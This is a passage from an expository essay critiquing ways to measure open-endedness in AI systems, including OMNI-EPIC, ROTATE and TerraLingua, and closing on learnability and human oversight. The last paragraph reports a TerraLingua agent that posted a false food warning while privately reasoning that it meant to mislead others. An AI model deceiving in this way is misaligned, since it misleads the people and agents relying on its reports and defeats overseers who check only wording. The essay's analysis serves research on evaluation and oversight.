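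The family trees contain better material for a test. Earle and colleagues trace two pictures of cars back through their published ancestors. The human line runs from a face to an eye, a frog and then a car, while the model's runs from an abstract bird to a car seat, a dashboard, a hood ornament and a car. People seem to make bigger changes at each step, which suggests more novelty, but the model's car may be easier to predict from its ancestors. An evaluator could show volunteers the start of each line and ask them to pick the next published picture from several candidates.

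### Asking a model what is interesting

Distance doesn't distinguish worthwhile differences from trivial ones. A robot could learn to kick a ball into a goal from endless slightly different positions, and each task would be new and learnable. To address this, OMNI, introduced by Jenny Zhang and colleagues in 2023, uses a foundation model to select learnable tasks that are also interesting. The idea is that a model trained on large amounts of human writing has learned what people find interesting, even though nobody has managed to express it as a formula.

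OMNI chose from a narrow range of tasks. *OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024) removed much of this restriction by having language models write the tasks as code. The program keeps an archive of tasks that its agents have solved or failed. It picks one at random, retrieves similar ones and prompts a language model to propose a task that is new, interesting and learnable. A language model turns the proposal into a simulated world with a reward function. The program then prompts a model to judge whether the new task is interesting compared with the most similar tasks in the archive. If it is, an agent trains on it.

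In one run, agents learned to cross a bridge with gaps and another with moving segments, and the program then proposed a bridge with both. Agents in that run completed 16 tasks and failed six, while the interestingness check rejected only one. The low rejection rate could mean that the proposals were good, or that the model checking the tasks applied the same standards as the model proposing them.

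To measure progress, Faldor and colleagues added a condition to ANNECS, the count of new environments that a system creates and solves. In their version, ANNECS-OMNI, a task counts only if a foundation model also judges it interesting given the tasks already solved. They compared OMNI-EPIC with a version without an archive and a version without interestingness checks, running each five times. OMNI-EPIC scored significantly higher than both, and its count kept rising for as long as their budget let them run it.

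This is a better measure than ANNECS because generating many nearly identical tasks should no longer raise the score. But the design of the comparison favours OMNI-EPIC. The program discards tasks that a model rates as uninteresting, and the metric then uses a model's ratings of the remaining tasks on almost the same question. The version without the checks does not filter its tasks this way. Its lower score shows that the filter affects what the metric counts, but does not show that people would find the filtered tasks more interesting.

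Faldor and colleagues also measured diversity with a separate embedding model. They reduced each task's embedding to two dimensions, laid a grid over the result and counted the occupied cells. OMNI-EPIC filled more cells than either of the other versions, which is useful evidence because this measure doesn't involve a judgment of interestingness. They report a p-value below 0.05 from a Mann–Whitney test on three runs per version, but an exact test on so few can't go below 0.05, so the statistical support is weaker than the reported p-value suggests.

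In a study, 50 people judged whether agents had completed their tasks, and their judgments agreed with the program's 72.7% of the time. This suggests a fair number of errors in the "solved" part of ANNECS-OMNI. The study did not test the "interesting" part.

Hughes and colleagues use the term "proxy observer" for a model that steers a system from within, and distinguish it from the true external observer. Their definition allows a system to be open-ended from its own point of view. A rising ANNECS-OMNI score might support that kind of claim, but a claim that the system is open-ended to people needs people's judgments, at least on a sample large enough to check the model's.

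### Whether any fixed measure can work

Artificial-life researchers Susan Stepney and Simon Hickinbotham, who recommend moving from generic to system-specific measures, think that trying to quantify open-endedness misses the point. Their objection would apply even to a model whose judgments perfectly matched those of people today.

Stepney and Hickinbotham build on an account of novelty from *Defining and simulating open-ended novelty* (Banzhaf, Baumgaertner and colleagues, 2016). In this account, an observer uses a model to describe a system's parts and how they behave, and expresses that model in the more general concepts of a meta-model. Some novelties, such as a new combination of known genes, fit the existing model. Others require the observer to change the model, or even the meta-model. According to Stepney and Hickinbotham, an open-ended system will eventually move outside its current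 model, and therefore outside any measure based on that model. They would rather researchers study the mechanisms that produce open-endedness than simply try to quantify it.

Stepney and Hickinbotham's main example is Stringmol, an artificial chemistry in which strings of code react with one another and parasites exploit the strings that do the copying. *Innovation, Variation, and Emergence in an Automata Chemistry* (2020) reports novelties of all three kinds. Stringmol itself could exploit some of them, but others were apparent only to an outside observer. When Stepney and Hickinbotham later analysed eight long runs, they designed several measures around particular innovations in the arms race with parasites.

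*Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* (2025) raises a similar problem with evolutionary activity statistics, which track how long chosen components persist in a population. The evaluator has to choose these components arbitrarily at the start. Soros, Adams and colleagues (2024) note in *On Creativity and Open-Endedness* that artificial life has no standard measure to use instead.

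A version of the objection can be proved for ASAL's score. The embeddings behave like points on a sphere with a fixed number of dimensions, and only finitely many points on such a sphere can all be more than a given distance apart. In an endless run, only finitely many frames can score above any positive level, such as 0.01, so the score must fall towards zero however inventive the simulation is. With hundreds of dimensions, this number of frames is far too large to matter in practice, but a simulation could much sooner produce differences that CLIP doesn't represent.

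Hughes and colleagues explicitly disagree with Stepney and Hickinbotham, because they think fixing the observer is enough to make the claim objective. The main strength of their reply is that their observer learns.

 

When a system starts to behave in ways the observer's current model doesn't capture, prediction error rises and the observer can revise the model. This answers much of the objection for an observer that learns, but not for a score based on a frozen embedding. Even a learning observer has a loss that the evaluator fixed beforehand, so it can't detect features that the loss doesn't cover.

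Different observers could still disagree about which systems are open-ended. Hughes and colleagues call it an open question whether all reasonable observers would agree. They say observers should eventually agree if "reasonable" means that their predictions eventually approximate Solomonoff induction, an idealized method that considers every computer program that could have produced the data and gives more weight to shorter ones.

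This is a weak guarantee in practice. No computer can carry out Solomonoff induction exactly, and the guarantee may take hold only long after any experiment has ended. The observers would also need the same loss. Even then, ideal observers may agree on an unhelpful answer. The Game of Life follows a fixed rule without randomness, so an ideal predictor that saw the whole grid would learn to predict each next frame almost perfectly. The automaton would therefore produce little surprise, even though Kumar and colleagues use it as their standard of open-endedness.

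The Picbreeder results show that practical observers can disagree widely. Earle and colleagues fixed the captioning model, which gave them a well-defined score that varied little between seeds. By that score, the archives with 1,000 personalities matched the human archive, yet the researchers could see that many of the pictures were meaningless. This doesn't refute the conjecture about reasonable observers, because the captioning model is far from an ideal predictor and the score isn't a prediction error. But it does mean that an objective result for one observer can't be treated as a result about people.

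Earle and colleagues discovered the problem by looking at the pictures, then proposed measuring how much repeated captions vary. Stepney and Hickinbotham recommend this order, but Earle and colleagues would still have to apply the new measure to fresh runs for a fair test.

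## Measuring learnability and useful information

Training an observer on a system's history and measuring how well it predicts what comes later tests the 2024 definition more directly than embedding scores or ratings of interestingness do.

### A direct test

Suppose a system has produced 1,000 short texts. The evaluator commits to an observer and a loss, in this case a small language model and the logarithmic loss from the noisy television example. She divides the texts, in order, into ten blocks of 100. She trains the observer on block 1, saves a copy and scores it on blocks 2 to 10. Then she trains it on blocks 1 and 2, scores it on blocks 3 to 10, and continues until only block 10 is left to score. Filling the resulting loss table means scoring 100 texts for each of its 45 cells, or 4,500 in total. She repeats the procedure on fresh runs of the system and averages the tables.

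Blocks make the test practical, but averaging over them hides exceptions. If the observer learns nothing from one text about some later text, that violates learnability, but the average won't show it. The evaluator also has to decide whether to divide each loss by the length of the text. If she doesn't, a system that merely writes longer and longer texts will look novel.

The evaluator should give the observer the position in the sequence of each text it predicts. Otherwise the observer makes the same prediction for every later text, and a steady trend that it could have extrapolated looks like growing novelty. The observer may also extrapolate badly, so the evaluator should repeat the test with the texts in random order. Shuffling removes any real trend, so if the losses still rise with position, the observer is causing the rise.

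Forgetting can distort the columns. Neural networks tend to lose old knowledge when they train on new data, so an observer that trains only on the newest block may get worse at predicting block 10 because it has forgotten block 1. Retraining from scratch on the whole history at each stage avoids this but takes five times as much training. Hughes and colleagues, however, treat forgetting as a real limit of the observer. If the claim is that people find a system open-ended, the result should include the effects of people's forgetting.

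The observer may also have seen similar artifacts before the test. A language model trained on the internet may predict the texts well from the start, so its loss hardly falls, and the evaluator wrongly concludes that the system isn't learnable. This is especially likely if another language model with similar training data wrote the texts. An observer without earlier training avoids this problem, but its loss will fall at first mainly because it is learning English. To test whether the observer also learned from this run's history, the evaluator can train a second copy on the same number of texts from a different run. If that copy predicts block 10 equally well, the observer has learned the system's general style and this run's history didn't improve its predictions, though the system would still meet the definition of learnability.

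Noise is harder to deal with, because an evaluator who subtracts an estimate of the irreducible noise from the loss has to decide which randomness to include in that estimate. A random walk, for example, is a number that goes up or down by 1 at each step on the toss of a coin. If the evaluator has seen the walk up to step t, her best prediction of its value at a later step T is its current value, and the expected squared error is T − t. The error rises with T and falls with t, so a random walk is open-ended by the 2024 definition.

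The evaluator could estimate the noise by returning the system to its state just before artifact T and rerunning the last step many times. The variance across these reruns is 1, and subtracting it leaves T − t − 1, which still meets both conditions. If she reruns the system from artifact t instead, the variance is T − t, and subtracting it leaves 0. This rules out the random walk, but it would also discount real innovations that began by chance, such as a useful mutation, so neither choice seems right for every system.

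### ROTATE's teammates

*ROTATE* (Wang, Nativi and colleagues, 2025) states that its training method meets the 2024 definition. The method trains an agent to cooperate with unfamiliar partners in two games, one about cooking in a shared kitchen and the other about collecting food. A generator creates teammates that the agent cooperates badly with, the agent trains with them, and the generator then looks for teammates that expose the improved agent's remaining weaknesses. In the definition's terms, the teammates are the artifacts and the agent is the observer.

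The generator searches for teammates with high regret, which is the score a teammate could earn with its ideal partner minus the score it earns with the agent. If those scores are 100 and 60, the regret is 40. Maximizing regret alone can produce teammates that sabotage the game, so the generator also favours teammates that do well with their ideal partners.

The main results are scores with unfamiliar partners, where the method achieved a higher average than six competing methods on five of six tasks. This is good evidence that the agent learned to cooperate, but neither the score nor the regret measures prediction error. An agent could score well with a teammate it can't predict if the two can work separately.

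The definition doesn't specify the loss, so an evaluator could instead use regret. She would freeze the agent at successive stages and pair each copy with all the later teammates. A frozen copy's regret might not rise with later teammates, because the generator designs each teammate to exploit the current agent rather than an earlier copy. She would also check whether regret with a given late teammate keeps falling as the agent trains with earlier ones.

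Even if the method passed, the result would apply only to the agent the generator is trying to challenge. Wang, Nativi and their co-authors found seven conventions among the teammates from one kitchen, such as passing onions across the counter or always walking clockwise. A person watching might soon find these teammates predictable.

### Compression in place of prediction

Hughes and colleagues also give a version of their definition based on compression. The observer encodes each artifact as a string of bits, using what it has learned from the history. Write L(t,T) for the length of the code for artifact T after the observer has seen t artifacts. The conditions are

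Novelty: ∀t, ∀T > t, ∃T′ > T: L(t,T′) > L(t,T)

Learnability: ∀T, ∀t < T, ∀t′ with t < t′ < T: L(t′,T) < L(t,T)

If the history is fixed, every artifact is followed by a later one that needs a longer code. A longer history always shortens the code for a given artifact. The code may be lossy, as long as the error in the reconstructed artifact stays below a set limit.

Hughes and colleagues only conjecture that this version is equivalent to the original under appropriate conditions. This is plausible because an ideal code uses about −log₂ p bits for an artifact of probability p (3 bits if p is 1/8), so code length is close to the logarithmic loss.

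Read literally, though, the two versions differ. A code has a whole number of bits, so each additional artifact in the history must shorten it by at least one bit. The code for artifact 1,000 has to shrink 998 times, so it must start with at least 998 bits. Code lengths that meet the compression conditions must therefore grow without limit. Expected losses can fall by fractions, so losses of 1 − 1/T + 1/t meet the original conditions and always stay below 2. A proof of equivalence would have to allow fractional code lengths. It would also have to deal with randomness, because the compression conditions don't take an average.

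An ordinary compression program can estimate L(t,T) for texts. The evaluator compresses the history alone, then with the new text added, and subtracts the first size from the second. Suppose an agent copies word for word a survival guide that is already in the history. Compressed alone, the copy is as large as the original, but it adds only a few bytes to the compressed history because the program can refer back to the original. A string of random letters adds about as many bytes to the compressed history as it takes up when compressed alone.

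The compressed size of a single artifact can't measure novelty or learnability, because it is the same wherever the artifact appears in the run. A text's surprisal under a fixed language model (the model's logarithmic loss on that text) has a similar limitation. The model never trains on the run, so it gives only the row of the loss table for an observer who has seen no artifacts. Putting earlier texts in the model's prompt would add rows, until the prompt is full.

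### Texts left in a shared world

*TerraLingua* (2026), from Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin, used both of these history-free measures and two that depend on history. Its language-model agents lived on a 50-by-50 grid, where they searched for food, exchanged messages and energy, reproduced, and died after at most 100 steps. They could also leave texts on the grid for others to read, edit or destroy. Each run began with 20 agents and ended when the population died out or after 3,000 steps. The researchers tested eight conditions with five random seeds each.

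In the core condition, food was scarce and agents received only the last step of their history. In the abundant-food condition, they received the last 20 steps. In a third condition, agents could write texts but not read them. Language models analysed the logs after the runs ended.

| Condition | Average run (steps) | Highly novel texts | Average maximum lineage depth | Depth per step | Complexity |
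|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core | 1,671 | 0.21% | 175 | 0.10 | 0.68 |
| Abundant food | 419 | 1.06% | 102 | 0.24 | 0.63 |
| Unreadable texts | 2,251 | 0.12% | 51 | 0.02 | 0.60 |

Depth per step is the average maximum depth divided by the average length of a run. The researchers conclude that abundant food led to more novel texts but less building on earlier ones. They argue that open-endedness requires novelty, deep lineages and rising complexity, and that the core condition came closest to combining all three. The evidence for this contrast is weak.

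The researchers measured novelty by having Claude Sonnet 4.5 rate each text from 0 to 5 against all earlier texts in the run, then averaging five ratings. They counted texts that scored above 4.2 as highly novel. The text "Hello, I'm alive!" scored 5 at step 0, while a request for energy at step 55 scored 0.2. Each rating compares a text with earlier ones at the time it arrives, so the ratings don't measure novelty in the 2024 sense.

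Early texts have little competition, which may raise the share of highly novel texts in short runs. This can't be the only influence, because runs in another condition, where the prompt encouraged creativity, averaged just 108 steps, and only 0.19% of its texts were highly novel.

To trace lineages, the researchers had Claude Haiku 4.5 examine what each text's writer had seen, remembered and reasoned, then infer which earlier texts had influenced it. They kept links with a confidence of at least 0.7 and measured the longest chain of ancestors. Lineage is the closest of their measures to learnability, because a text that builds on earlier ones should be easier to predict from them. But chains have more time to grow in longer runs, and per step they grew more than twice as fast with abundant food as in the core condition.

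The core condition also gave agents less history, so a fairer comparison is a condition with scarce food and the same 20 steps of history. In that condition, the maximum depth averaged 200 over runs of 755 steps, or 0.26 per step, almost the same rate as with abundant food. The researchers also normalize depth, but they divide by the deepest lineage in each run, which doesn't correct for the run's length.

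The inferred links are open to doubt because the chains still reached an average maximum of 51 when agents couldn't read any texts. Ideas may have spread through messages and the agents' own memories, or the model may have inferred links that didn't exist. An evaluator could test whether an inferred ancestor helps an observer predict its descendant more than a randomly chosen earlier text does.

The complexity score combines four measures of a text, each rescaled to between 0 and 1: how rare its words are in Wikipedia, its compressed size, its surprisal under the language model GPT-2 medium, and the depth of its grammatical structure. The researchers note that none of these depends on the run's history. Agents could therefore copy one elaborate guide a thousand times and keep the average high. Words that never appear in Wikipedia count as the rarest, so agents' names such as "Spark2_child3_5_1_1"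 could raise the score without making a text more sophisticated.

The researchers mention comparing the model's analyses with human assessments but report no result, so it is unclear whether people would agree with the novelty ratings or the lineages. An evaluator could run the direct test on the public logs, although five runs per condition would give only rough averages.

### Information that improves performance

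Zhu and Van Roy (2026) argue in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning* that passing the direct test wouldn't show that a system's abilities were growing, because an agent can keep producing novel and learnable behaviour without learning anything that improves its performance. They propose measuring useful information instead.

They work with bandit problems, named after slot machines. An agent repeatedly chooses an action and receives a reward that depends on unknown facts about the environment, written θ. The bit-equivalent of a reward level ρ is the least information about θ that an agent needs to choose an action with an expected reward of at least ρ:

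B(ρ) = inf I(θ; A), over all choices of A with expected reward ≥ ρ

Here A is the action, and I(θ; A) is the mutual information between θ and A, which measures how closely the action depends on the facts. Suppose one of four slot machines always pays 1 and the others pay nothing. Choosing at random earns 1/4 on average and requires no information. Earning 1 every time requires ln 4, or about 1.39 nats (two bits), of information to identify the machine that pays.

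Zhu and Van Roy call an environment open-ended if some agent can make the bit-equivalent of its expected reward, averaged over the first T steps, grow at least in proportion to T. Any bandit with a finite number of actions is therefore not open-ended. Specifying one of n actions takes at most ln n units of information, so the bit-equivalent can't exceed ln n.

An agent can learn an unlimited amount without most of it being useful. Suppose it chooses among slot machines, and each always pays its own fixed amount, a number with infinitely many decimal places. A single pull reveals infinite information, but to earn the most, the agent only needs to know which machine pays best.

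Zhu and Van Roy's example of an open-ended environment has infinitely many switches. Each has an unknown value, drawn from a normal distribution with mean −1 and standard deviation 1, and the agent's reward is the sum of the values of the switches it turns on, plus noise. Only about 16% of the switches have a positive value, and turning on switches without knowing their values lowers the expected reward. An agent that knows m values exactly can expect to earn about 0.083m, so learning more values always raises its expected reward. They prove that an agent can achieve the required growth by considering a limited number of switches and gradually raising that number. An agent can't achieve this growth if the number stays fixed.

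The random walk supports their objection because it meets the 2024 definition, but watching it doesn't make anyone better at a task. An evaluator could choose a loss that covers only features relevant to performance, but predicting good solutions is still different from producing them, so meeting the definition doesn't guarantee growing capability.

This doesn't refute the definition. Hughes and colleagues' main argument doesn't require every open-ended system to become more capable. Zhu and Van Roy also classify environments rather than the systems in them. Their environment of switches counts as open-ended even if the agent in it learns nothing, because a better agent could learn from it.

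Their test would be hard to apply to the systems researchers want to evaluate. As they acknowledge, it covers only bandits, where an action affects the immediate reward but doesn't change the environment. In *TerraLingua*, a text left by one agent can change what later agents do. Computing the bit-equivalent also requires a probability distribution over possible environments, and there is no obvious choice for a population of language-model agents.

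### Learnability and human oversight

A system's capabilities could keep growing after people can no longer learn from it. Hughes and colleagues consider this a safety problem, because people need to understand at least part of what a system's new artifacts mean to oversee it. If the artifacts become too complex, people can't give informed guidance, and the system stops being open-ended to them because it is no longer learnable. Hughes and colleagues suggest interpretability research, which studies how models work internally, and systems designed to explain themselves or teach people. The lessons grandmasters learned from AlphaZero are a small example of such teaching.

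Human learnability would be worth tracking for this reason, but the formal condition is too weak for oversight. If a person's expected error on a future artifact falls from 9 to 8.99 and then to 8.989, the condition holds even though she has learned almost nothing. An overseer needs her error to be low by the time each artifact arrives, and the definition doesn't require that.

The loss also has to cover the features that matter for safety. In one *TerraLingua* run, an agent left a warning that food was sparse in the south, but wrote in its private reasoning that it meant to mislead others and leave itself a clear path. Reports about food were among the most common texts, so an observer that predicted only the wording might find the warning unsurprising, whereas an overseer would need to predict whether the warning was true.
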